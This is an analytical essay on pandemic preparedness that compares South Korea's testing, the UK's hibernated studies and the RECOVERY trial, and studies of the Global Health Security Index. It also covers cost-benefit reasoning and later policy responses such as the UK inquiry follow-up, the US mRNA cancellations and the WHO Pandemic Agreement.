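Testing and tracing probably don't explain the whole difference in deaths, since countries could evidently avoid a disaster in 2020 without South Korea's reforms. Japan had no domestic outbreak of SARS or MERS to learn from and tested a far smaller share of its people than South Korea in early 2020, yet it recorded only about 3,500 deaths that year, or 28 per million. New Zealand recorded 25 deaths in total after closing its border and imposing a strict lockdown in March.

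Border controls probably helped Taiwan a good deal, since it barred most visitors from mainland China in early February. They explain less in South Korea, which barred travellers from Hubei, Wuhan's province, but continued to admit others from China. Geography can't be the main explanation either, because the UK is an island too. The number of infected people who arrived before anyone was looking for them seems to have mattered more, and the UK received a great many from elsewhere in Europe. Most people in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan were also willing to wear masks from the beginning, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate the effect of that habit from the effects of government measures.

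The Daegu outbreak is better evidence for testing than the national totals. The virus was already spreading inside the country when officials discovered the outbreak, so neither the border nor geography could stop it, and people's usual habits had not prevented it. South Korea found more than 800 new cases on 29 February and fewer than 100 on 15 March, without a national lockdown. Officials obtained a list of members of the church at the centre of the outbreak and tested them in large numbers. Many people in Daegu also stayed at home, and an outbreak centred on one organisation is unusually easy to trace, but the testing system very probably deserves much of the credit.

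South Korea could trace and isolate far more cases than the UK before it had to give up on stopping the virus. Christopher Wormald, the senior British health official, described this to the inquiry as "a much higher threshold of containment". But South Korea also used its powers to publish patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. Officials reduced the detail after the national human rights commission objected.

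### Studies in hibernation

The UK was much better prepared to do research during an epidemic, partly because of a disappointment in 2009. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers began studying that year's influenza pandemic quickly, but some finished too late to influence patients' care. A study funded separately in 2008 had published results within weeks of the first British cases.

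In 2012 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a government funder, paid for a set of studies to be prepared before the next pandemic. Researchers wrote the protocols, obtained ethical approval, agreed on how to collect data and ran pilots where they could. They then put the studies on hold. The UK committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such studies between 2009 and January 2020. In 2018 the NIHR asked the researchers to adapt their studies to other new infections, which turned out to be the most useful change to them.

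Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio*, reported in spring 2020 that the researchers had activated eight of the nine:

| Study | Purpose | What happened in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Telephone surveys of public behaviour | Started first, with almost no changes |
| CCP-UK | Data and samples from hospital patients | More than 3,250 patients by 31 March |
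| RTM | Forecasts of an epidemic's course | Already in use for seasonal influenza; predicted demand for intensive care |
| UKOSS | Infection in pregnancy | Started, with only the disease changed |
| PAINTED | Deciding which emergency patients need admission | Started as PRIEST, with ambulance services added |
| FLU-CATs | Helping GPs decide whom to send to hospital | Started, with telephone consultations added |
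| EAVE | Effects of vaccines and drugs in Scotland | Expanded, but still awaiting permissions |
| ASAP | Trial of a steroid in hospital patients | Became part of the RECOVERY trial |
| PIPS | Blood samples to measure how far infection had spread | Not activated |

The count of eight is slightly generous. The Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit, which managed ASAP, states that it never activated the trial or recruited a patient. EAVE could not yet use its new data, although it later produced some of the first evidence of how well vaccines worked across a whole population. The people who ran the studies also reported these results, and did so before most of the studies had produced findings. Even so, six or seven working studies within weeks is a good return on £3.8 million.

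To save money, PIPS relied on interviewers from the Health Survey for England, who visit people at home. It failed because the survey stopped those visits under social distancing. Its designers had noted in 2019 that PIPS depended on the visits continuing during a pandemic. In April 2020 the UK had to set up a new household infection survey to answer much the same question.

### How much RECOVERY owed to preparation

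The British RECOVERY trial compared several possible treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19 and announced its result for the steroid dexamethasone in June 2020. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who received only usual care. For patients on oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. The Medical Research Council (MRC, 2023) cites an estimate that the drug had saved a million lives worldwide by March 2021. It credits the trial's fast start to a decade of pandemic planning, though as a government research funder it has an interest in that conclusion.

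ASAP was designed to test dexamethasone in influenza patients at six milligrams a day, the same dose RECOVERY used. Simpson and colleagues call RECOVERY's dexamethasone arm "effectively an adaptation" of ASAP. Wei Shen Lim, who led ASAP, also joined RECOVERY's steering committee. Doctors disagreed about steroids and WHO was advising against their routine use, so having a team that had already planned a steroid trial may have helped make the case for testing one.

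However, preparing the ASAP trial in advance probably saved little time. Brittain, Meakin and colleagues aimed to recruit its first patient within four weeks of activation (*Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic*, 2015). RECOVERY's leaders at Oxford began writing its protocol on 10 March and enrolled their first patient nine days later.

ASAP might also have been too small to settle the matter. It was meant to recruit 2,200 patients, or about 1,100 in each group. Across all the patients in RECOVERY's comparison, 22.9% died with dexamethasone and 25.7% without it, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. With 1,100 in each group, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

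√(0.229 × 0.771 / 1,100 + 0.257 × 0.743 / 1,100) ≈ 1.8 points

Researchers normally treat a difference as convincing only if it is at least about two standard errors, or 3.6 points here. If the true effect was 2.8 points, ASAP would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a difference that large. Its main measure combined deaths with admissions to intensive care, which would have improved its chances somewhat. RECOVERY compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care, which was enough to give a clear answer.

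RECOVERY could recruit so many patients because the NHS already employed research staff in its hospitals. On 16 March 2020 the government told NIHR-funded staff to prioritise nationally sponsored COVID-19 research, as *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* describes, and the NIHR's network stopped setting up most other studies. About 175 hospitals took part in RECOVERY, all using the same simple protocol. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, by contrast, research teams competed for patients, and several of their trials were too small to be useful.

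ASAP contributed a drug, a dose and people who had already thought carefully about both, while the NHS network contributed most of the speed and scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* ask the government to commission more hibernated studies or make existing studies adaptable to a new outbreak. RECOVERY's history gives some reason to prefer adaptable studies, which would keep recruiting patients between emergencies.

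### How quickly unused capacity loses its value

Protective equipment lasts about five years, so its owner must either replace a fifth of it every year or let hospitals use the older items and refill the store behind them. The second option wastes very little, but it works only for items that hospitals use in large quantities anyway. Suppose they normally use u of an item each week and would use k times as many in a pandemic. A 15-week store then holds 15ku, and ordinary use over 260 weeks, the length of the shelf life, is 260u. Hospitals can use up the store before it expires only if

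15ku ≤ 260u, which means k ≤ 17

Before the pandemic, the central supplier provided only about half of the protective equipment that English hospital trusts used, which lowers the limit to about 9. Gloves and aprons probably pass this test. Tight-fitting masks and long gowns may not, because most wards rarely need them in normal times. Someone would have to keep buying them and throwing them away.

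The British government's strategy of March 2026 includes this kind of rotation, but Hallett warns that some of the improvements may not arrive until 2030. In April 2025, newly ordered gloves were taking a year to arrive, and that September the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still short of supplies.

Hibernated studies have no expiry date, but small problems keep arising. ASAP's team checked 40 hospitals every year and replaced the study's drugs as they expired. Simpson and colleagues describe hospital administrators who repeatedly tried to close studies because the studies had no patients. GPs moved away from the software that FLU-CATs used, and FluTEST's team had to consider households without landlines. The whole programme, including this upkeep, cost only around £350,000 a year, and most of its studies were still usable after seven years.

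Testing and tracing systems can last longer still if their parts have everyday uses. South Korea had to maintain its system for less than five years between MERS and COVID-19, but Taiwan had to maintain its own for more than sixteen years after SARS. Both countries relied largely on laws, and on laboratories and clinics that also handled other diseases. A laboratory built only for a pandemic is much harder to keep open. The UK opened the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa in 2021 to process COVID-19 tests in bulk and closed it in January 2023. Eighteen months later, Hallett advised governments to maintain the essential structure of their testing systems.

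## Whether preparation can be shown to have saved lives and money

Researchers can fairly easily check whether a stockpile had expired or a hibernated study had started, but it is much harder to tell whether countries that prepared more had fewer deaths. Those who tried usually began with a ranking of countries' preparedness published just before the pandemic.

### How the Global Health Security Index scored countries

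The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019, about two months before Wuhan's first public notice of the COVID-19 outbreak. The 195 countries assessed scored an average of 40.2 out of 100, and none was fully prepared, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

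The index has six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality, infrastructure and public trust. *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) describes the scoring as revised in 2021. Assessors score 96 items, then combine them into 37 indicators and those into the six categories. Each part has equal weight, so a country with good laboratories and plans can get a high total despite weak government. In the 2019 ranking, the United States came first overall but 19th on risk environment.

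Assessors used only public information about national capacities, so a published plan earned points even if no one could carry it out. NTI later explained that the American score did not account for testing by individual states, where much of the trouble occurred in 2020.

### Why prepared countries appeared to do worse

If the index measured something useful, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, giving a negative correlation. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between scores and deaths per million people, so higher-scoring countries tended to have somewhat more deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, noted that the index had failed most published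 tests.

The result depended partly on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 across the major EU countries and the UK early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The early figure may only reflect that the virus reached the richest and best-connected countries first. Those countries also got vaccines early, so the later figure isn't clear evidence that preparedness helped, either.

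Countries also count deaths differently, which is a bigger problem. A country with plenty of tests and good death records will report more COVID-19 deaths than one without them, even if the same number of people die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) directly links more complete data to preparedness, so comparing reported deaths makes prepared countries look worse than they should. Using excess deaths instead avoids much of this bias.

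Age matters too, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Researchers can allow for this by taking death rates at each age from a reference country and working out how many deaths another country would have had at those rates:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the reference country's COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that group in the country under study. A ratio below 1 means the country did better than the reference country.

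The two countries below are invented. The reference death rates are 10 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 0.5 per 1,000 people under 65.

| | Country A, well prepared | Country B, poorly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 400,000 |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18,000 | 3,500 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
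| Ratio of excess to expected deaths | 0.83 | 1.59 |

A did five times worse than B on reported deaths. It still did worse on excess deaths, but after adjustment for age it did almost twice as well as B.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in real data. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths per person in 2020 and 2021 was 0.11. After adjustment for age, with the United States as the reference country, it was −0.39.

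Age makes less difference among countries with similar populations. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, age-adjusted the figures for a selection of countries with detailed death records and found that their ranking hardly changed. So age can explain why rich countries appeared to do worse than poor ones, but probably not why the UK did worse than its neighbours.

### Trust, wealth and preparedness

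The best-known negative result comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Lancet*. It separated infections per person from deaths per infection, since a country might be good at stopping the virus but bad at treating patients, or the reverse. It adjusted infections for differences including season, altitude, income and population density, and deaths per infection for differences including age, obesity and smoking. It then tested 28 factors that governments might influence. Neither the Global Health Security Index, nor any of its six categories, nor WHO's evaluations of countries predicted either outcome.

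Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had fewer infections, though not fewer deaths per infection. If the relationship was causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%.

It is very uncertain whether trust itself affected how countries fared in the pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes. Low trust also tends to go with inequality and corruption, so it may be a sign of a wider social problem. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their country had handled the pandemic.

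Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness in 2023. After they adjusted for income as well as age, each extra five points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. There are several reasons to be cautious about this result:

- It depends on the source of the death estimates. The main analysis used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. With estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared for everything except the risk environment.
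- The income-adjusted result for the overall score had a p-value of 0.0015, which misses the authors' own threshold of 0.0009. They chose a strict threshold because they ran 57 tests, and it is arguably too strict for the study's main question.
- Several of the authors worked for NTI, and two had led work on the index itself.

Ledesma and colleagues point out that the WHO and *Economist* models rely more on reported deaths than IHME's does, which would bring back the bias against prepared countries. But where death records are poor, IHME estimates the missing deaths partly from other characteristics of the country. If those characteristics are correlated with preparedness, the model could produce some of the correlation that researchers find between preparedness and its death estimates.

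*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using only the 59 countries, most of them fairly rich, that had complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make any real effect harder to detect, but the weaker relationship is also what one would expect if the index mainly measures how rich and well run a country is.

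Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that scoring ten points higher on the index predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, but only outside island nations. Island nations had far fewer deaths whatever their score, probably because they could close their borders.

Headley and colleagues studied routine childhood vaccination instead of COVID-19 deaths. They compared changes in coverage after 2019 in the 22 countries that scored 57 or more with changes in the other 169, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. Coverage fell by about 0.9 percentage points less in the high-scoring countries. But 19 of the 22 were high-income. The researchers also chose 57 by trying every cut-off and taking the lowest one that showed a benefit, which makes a chance finding more likely.

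| Study | Countries | Outcome | Did higher scores go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | COVID-19 deaths per person | Not in 2020, but yes by July 2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | No |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 183 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Yes with IHME's estimates, no with two others |
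| Boyd and colleagues | 189 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Yes for 142 non-islands, no for 47 islands |
| Headley and colleagues | 191 | Childhood vaccination, 2020–22 | Yes, for scores of 57 or more |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths, 2020–24 | Yes in 2020 and 2021, but weaker among similar economies |

The early claim that preparedness made things worse almost certainly came from bad comparisons. The claim that it saved lives has some support, but mostly from measures of a country's risk environment, such as government effectiveness. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths. Having rehearsed response plans had a correlation of −0.12, which could easily be chance. The United States had the top preparedness score but ranked only 41st lowest in age-adjusted deaths among the 57 high-income countries.

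None of this shows that preparation is useless. A score that counts published plans is a poor measure of whether a country can act on them, which makes a real effect look smaller. An average over 37 indicators could also hide the effect of one or two that matter a lot, such as the testing system South Korea built after MERS.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Governments have to set budgets without waiting for better evidence. Let p be the chance of a pandemic in a given year, D the damage it would do, and r the share of that damage a preparation would avoid. The preparation is worth its yearly cost C if

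p × r × D > C

Some estimates of p and D existed before COVID-19. *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in September 2019, put the chance of pandemic influenza (p) at 4% a year and the damage to the United States (D) at between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $17 billion to $152 billion a year. The upper figure is too high, since severe pandemics are rarer than mild ones and the 4% covers both. But the worst case involved about half a million American deaths, and COVID-19 killed about twice that many Americans.

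This example uses invented central values for a preparation that costs the United States $5 billion a year. If p is 2%, D is $2 trillion and r is 25%, the benefit is $10 billion a year, twice the cost. The table changes one input at a time. The range for D comes from the Council, and the ranges for p and r are illustrative.

| Input | Central value | Range | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, yearly chance | 2% | 1% to 4% | $5 billion to $20 billion |
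| D, damage | $2 trillion | $413 billion to $3.79 trillion | $2 billion to $19 billion |
| r, share avoided | 25% | 1% to 60% | $0.4 billion to $24 billion |

Halving any of the three inputs halves the benefit. The least certain input is r, the share of the damage that preparation avoids, so it adds the most uncertainty to the result. With the other two inputs at their central values, preparation pays for itself if it avoids at least 12.5% of the damage.

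Analysts can easily set r too high by assuming that everything works. A preparation has to be usable when the pandemic comes, officials have to use it in time, and it has to be effective. Suppose that a stockpile could avoid 60% of the damage if all of it were usable and released in time, but that only 34% is usable (the share of England's masks that officials expected to be in date by April 2020) and there is a 50% chance that officials release it in time. Then r is 0.60 × 0.34 × 0.5, or about 10%, and the yearly benefit falls to $4 billion, which is less than the cost of a preparation that had seemed well worth having.

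### The value of spare vaccine factories

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) propose spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies, enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. Making enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone took more than two years, according to a 2022 summary of the same research, published under the same title by BFI, an institute at the University of Chicago.

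The economists combined the chances of pandemics of different severities with the deaths, lost output and lost schooling that each would cause, rather than picking one p and one D. They estimated the frequencies from epidemics since 1600, a record that includes centuries without antibiotics or modern vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues put the expected losses from future pandemics at over $700 billion a year, or nearly $18 trillion in present value, which is what future losses are worth today after discounting. An earlier presentation, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), put them at $800 billion a year, which shows how rough such figures are.

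The programme would bring an estimated net gain of more than $500 billion in present value, compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. If the United States acted alone, the estimated gain would be over $60 billion.

Losses of $700 billion a year have a present value of $18 trillion at a discount rate of about 4%. At that rate, the programme costs about $185 billion, made up of $60 billion at the start and yearly payments worth $125 billion today. Adding the net gain of $500 billion to these costs gives a total benefit of about $685 billion. This puts r at roughly 685/18,000, or just under 4% of the expected losses. The programme would break even if r were about 1%.

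This makes the proposal more convincing than its enormous headline figure might suggest, since it doesn't require vaccines to prevent most of the damage. But an r of 4% is still an output of the model. The factories would be no use if the next virus were as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, and their staff might have to keep up their skills for decades without a pandemic.

### What nobody has measured

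Better data can improve estimates of p and D, but estimating r requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the preparation. Nobody can randomly assign countries to prepare or not, and severe pandemics are too rare for anyone to learn much by trial and error. Even for COVID-19 vaccines, which researchers have studied more closely than any other measure, estimates of the lives saved differ about eightfold. There is hardly any evidence for estimating the effects of stockpiles and rehearsals.

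A past r may also be a poor guide to the next one. Masks and vaccines might work much better or worse against a different virus, and a government that used its plans well once might not do so again. Cost-benefit estimates can show how effective a preparation would need to be, but not whether it will be that effective.

Cheap preparations can often be justified without a precise estimate of r, the share of damage they avoid. The UK's hibernated studies cost about £350,000 a year. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year and the damage to the UK is £100 billion, which is surely too low after COVID-19, the studies pay for themselves if they avoid one part in 5,700 of that damage. But for a programme costing billions a year, a plausible mistake about r can make the difference between a good investment and a bad one.

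## Why some preparations lasted and others lapsed

Cost does not explain which preparations survived until 2020. The UK's hibernated studies cost little and lasted, but officials never finished the paper on South Korea recommended after Exercise Alice, which would have cost almost nothing. The table compares seven kinds of preparation on factors other than cost. Its entries are judgements, based mainly on what happened in the UK, the US and South Korea.

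| Preparation | Useful in ordinary times? | Needed a political decision in the crisis? | How fast it decayed | Owner | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Yes, for other diseases | No | Hardly at all | Universities and research funders | Strong |
| Platform technology | Yes, for other products | Yes, to pay for fast trials and factories | Slowly, while companies used it | Companies | Strong |
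| Plans | Very little | Yes | Within a few years | Health departments | Weak |
| Exercises | Some training value | Yes, to carry out the lessons | Quickly, unless someone acted on the lessons | Often nobody, once the exercise ended | Very weak |
| Stockpiles | Only for goods that hospitals use daily | Yes, to release and restock them | About five years | Managers without enough money | Mixed, since much of the stock was unusable |
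| Testing systems | Yes, if built on ordinary laboratories | Yes, to bring in private laboratories | Slowly in daily use, quickly otherwise | National disease agencies | Fairly strong, mostly from South Korea |
| Hibernated studies | No | Hardly, since the funder could activate them | Slowly, with yearly upkeep | Named research teams | Good that they started, weaker that they saved lives |

Whether a preparation lasted depended largely on whether it had an everyday use, which kept the work going even when nobody was thinking about the next pandemic. Researchers kept improving lipid nanoparticles to deliver drugs, and South Korean hospitals ran their laboratories every day for patients with other illnesses.

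Hibernated studies had no ordinary use, but each had an owner, a lead researcher with a contract, and the NIHR paid for the upkeep. The American stockpile had managers too, but they couldn't afford to replace the masks used in 2009, so an owner also needs a budget. Exercises had the weakest ownership. The people who ran them wrote down the lessons, but carrying them out fell to departments with other work to do. When COVID-19 arrived, the UK had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016.

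Some preparations also worked without a minister choosing to use them. No politician had to approve adding two prolines to the spike protein, whereas stockpiles and plans help only if someone decides to use them. Vaccine trials did need political approval for their funding, but by then the danger was obvious and voters wanted a vaccine.

The comparison probably makes research look better than it should, because historians of the vaccines start from successes, while inquiries into plans and stockpiles start from failures.

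### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested one explanation for the neglect of preparedness, that voters don't reward it. They compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with the results of presidential elections in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness made no detectable difference to its vote.

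The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief in this period and about $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so voters seem to have rewarded presidents for the less useful kind of spending. The $15 estimate is less certain than the result about votes, because it depends on how much damage would have occurred without the preparedness spending. It is also based mostly on disasters such as floods and storms, which return to the same places far more often than pandemics do.

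Later research qualifies the idea that voters are short-sighted. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the German government's response to the Elbe floods of August 2002. The governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in the flooded areas at the election a month later. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none by 2009. Some voters evidently remember relief for years, which makes providing it even more attractive to politicians.

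Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) argue in *Preventing Prevention* that even rational voters might not reward preparedness. Voters can see a flood, so they know relief is needed, but they can't easily tell necessary prevention from wasteful spending. In their mathematical model, this difficulty is enough to make politicians do too little to prevent disasters. If they are right, urging voters to think further ahead would not help much, but trustworthy outside evidence about which projects are needed might.

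Politicians also rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from preparing for a pandemic. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, the chance of at least one during a four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. A minister who pays for a stockpile therefore has about a 92% chance of leaving office before anyone needs it.

The incentives change after a failure that voters remember. During the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korean President Park Geun-hye's approval rating fell below 30%, and parliament began changing the law within weeks. Taiwan's reforms also followed an outbreak, SARS.

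### What the UK did with its inquiry's advice

COVID-19 killed far more people in the UK than MERS did in South Korea, so one might expect the UK's reforms to be at least as large. Hallett's first report, published in July 2024, made ten recommendations on preparedness. The table compares six of them, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists them, with the government's position a year later in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

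| What the inquiry asked for | What the UK government did |
|---|---|
| One cabinet-level committee on preparedness, chaired by the leader or deputy leader | Set up a committee under another senior minister and marked the recommendation closed |
| An end to single departments leading on emergencies that affect the whole country | Kept lead departments, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader |
| One UK-wide strategy for such emergencies | Declined, and relied on a Resilience Action Plan and separate internal plans for each major risk |
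| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Scheduled one for autumn 2025, and proposed a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Publication of each exercise's findings within three months | Said that it might take up to 12 months |
| An independent body, set up by law, to assess preparedness | Declined, and planned panels of outside experts from April 2026 |

The government kept lead departments because it believes that those who deal with a subject every day know it best, and that duplicating their work centrally would make it less clear who is responsible. This is reasonable, but the health department also led on pandemics before 2020 and produced a plan written for influenza.

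The refusal to create an independent body may matter more. The expert panels are meant to publish their conclusions, as the inquiry wanted, but they exist because the Cabinet Office asks for them. A future minister who loses interest can stop asking, whereas abolishing a body set up by law would require a vote in Parliament.

Governments also describe recommendations as closed when work remains. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) counts six of its nine relevant recommendations as delivered and closed. For example, the Scottish Government has sent the inquiry a closing report on risk assessment, but its new risk assessment is not due until late 2027. A group of Scottish ministers that was supposed to meet every six months received a written update in early 2026 instead, and by July the government had set no date for the next meeting. There has also been real progress, as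 all four UK governments have signed an agreement to share data quickly in a crisis.

Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, which campaigned for the inquiry, has made its own assessment of the UK government's progress on the 36 recommendations in the first three reports. According to Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, the group rated 11 as on track and 6 as rejected, and found that 19 lacked full commitments or the necessary action. The group has reason to be strict because it wants to put pressure on ministers. The group's own *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* includes a "moderate progress" category, so some of the 19 are probably progressing.

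Even so, 11 out of 36 is better than the usual record. According to the same group, about 30 inquiries into British healthcare scandals over three decades made more than 1,400 recommendations, but researchers found evidence of governments carrying out only about 300 of them. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* explains that recommendations have no legal force so that elected politicians remain responsible for decisions. The law on inquiries doesn't even require ministers to reply. Once an inquiry ends, its chair has no power over what happens next, and the recommendations have the same ownership problem as the lessons of an exercise.

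### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

The UK held its pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, on schedule. Its three main dates were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Officials practised responding to an invented enterovirus from a fictional island, from its emergence through containment and mitigation. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Using one forced officials to think about something other than influenza. Every government department took part in what the UK government calls the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history (*£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*).

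On the inquiry's timetable, a report on those three days would have been due by the end of January 2026. That month a minister told the House of Lords that the report would appear the following winter, after a final phase on recovery planned for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government treats this phase as part of the exercise, so in its view the reporting period had not yet begun. People who took part in September 2025 would have to wait more than a year for the full findings.

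The government used early findings in its new pandemic strategy of March 2026, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. One finding was that officials, particularly in local areas, needed to know more clearly who makes which decisions. American planners had warned of the same problem before COVID-19.

The UK government (2026) promises response plans for England that cover all five main routes by which a disease can spread. The respiratory plan came first, and officials tested a draft of it during Pegasus. The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period, but funding after that depends on future spending reviews. The government is also building a biosecurity centre in Harlow, which it does not expect to be fully open until 2038.

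The government has already missed some of its deadlines. The strategy was due in autumn 2025 but came out later. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office promised to publish its expectations of lead departments by the end of the year, and the strategy still listed this as something to do. These delays are short compared with the nine years between the 2011 strategy and COVID-19. But the government made these promises while an inquiry was still publishing reports, which is when ministers have most reason to keep them.

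### The American mRNA cancellations

The US government withdrew support from mRNA, the technology behind the first authorised Covid-19 vaccines. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth $766 million for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including H5N1 bird flu. On 5 August it announced that BARDA, which had backed Moderna's Zika vaccine before the pandemic, would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

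Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He also argued that a single mutation could make them ineffective, and said the money would go to safer vaccines with broader protection. Some projects in their final stages could continue, and the department did not end its other work on mRNA. A week later, Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the NIH, argued instead in the *Washington Post* that the technology had failed to earn the public's trust, which an emergency vaccine needs.

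Many vaccine scientists replied that Kennedy was judging the vaccines by the wrong measure. Protection against infection fades within months, but the vaccines' main benefit is preventing severe illness and death. Mutations are a problem for other vaccines too, and developers can update an mRNA vaccine faster than most. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, said he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years.

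The department had already chosen an alternative, a programme of about $500 million for vaccines made from whole killed viruses. These might give broader protection because they expose the immune system to more of the virus. But Sinovac's COVID-19 vaccine is of this type, and in Hong Kong two doses of it protected older people less well than two doses of mRNA vaccine. Bhattacharya's argument is harder to dismiss, since a vaccine that people refuse will not protect them. Critics answered that Kennedy had spent years encouraging distrust of vaccines.

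The mRNA method will survive the cancellations because companies use it for other vaccines and for experimental cancer treatments. The projects most at risk are those with no commercial market, such as testing a vaccine against a bird flu that may never spread between people. CEPI took over a small part of this work in December 2025, when it agreed to give Moderna up to $54 million for a large trial of the company's H5N1 vaccine. Work on SARS vaccines had lapsed at the same stage because interest faded, whereas officials cancelled the mRNA projects.

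### The Pandemic Agreement and the 100-day goal

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States was leaving WHO and took no part. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

Under the agreement's central exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it free. But governments could not agree on how this would work and left the details to an annex. Negotiators discussed a first draft in November 2025 and were still divided over issues such as whether companies should have to sign contracts before using the shared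 material.

Countries can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The Assembly was originally due to consider the annex in May 2026. Even on that schedule, the agreement was unlikely to bind any country before 2027.

A smaller reform, amending the existing International Health Regulations, moved faster. Countries adopted the amendments in 2024, and they took effect in September 2025 except in countries that had rejected them, such as the US. The amendments create a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one WHO declared on 30 January 2020. This may help, but governments that did little after the 2020 declaration could also ignore a higher-level one.

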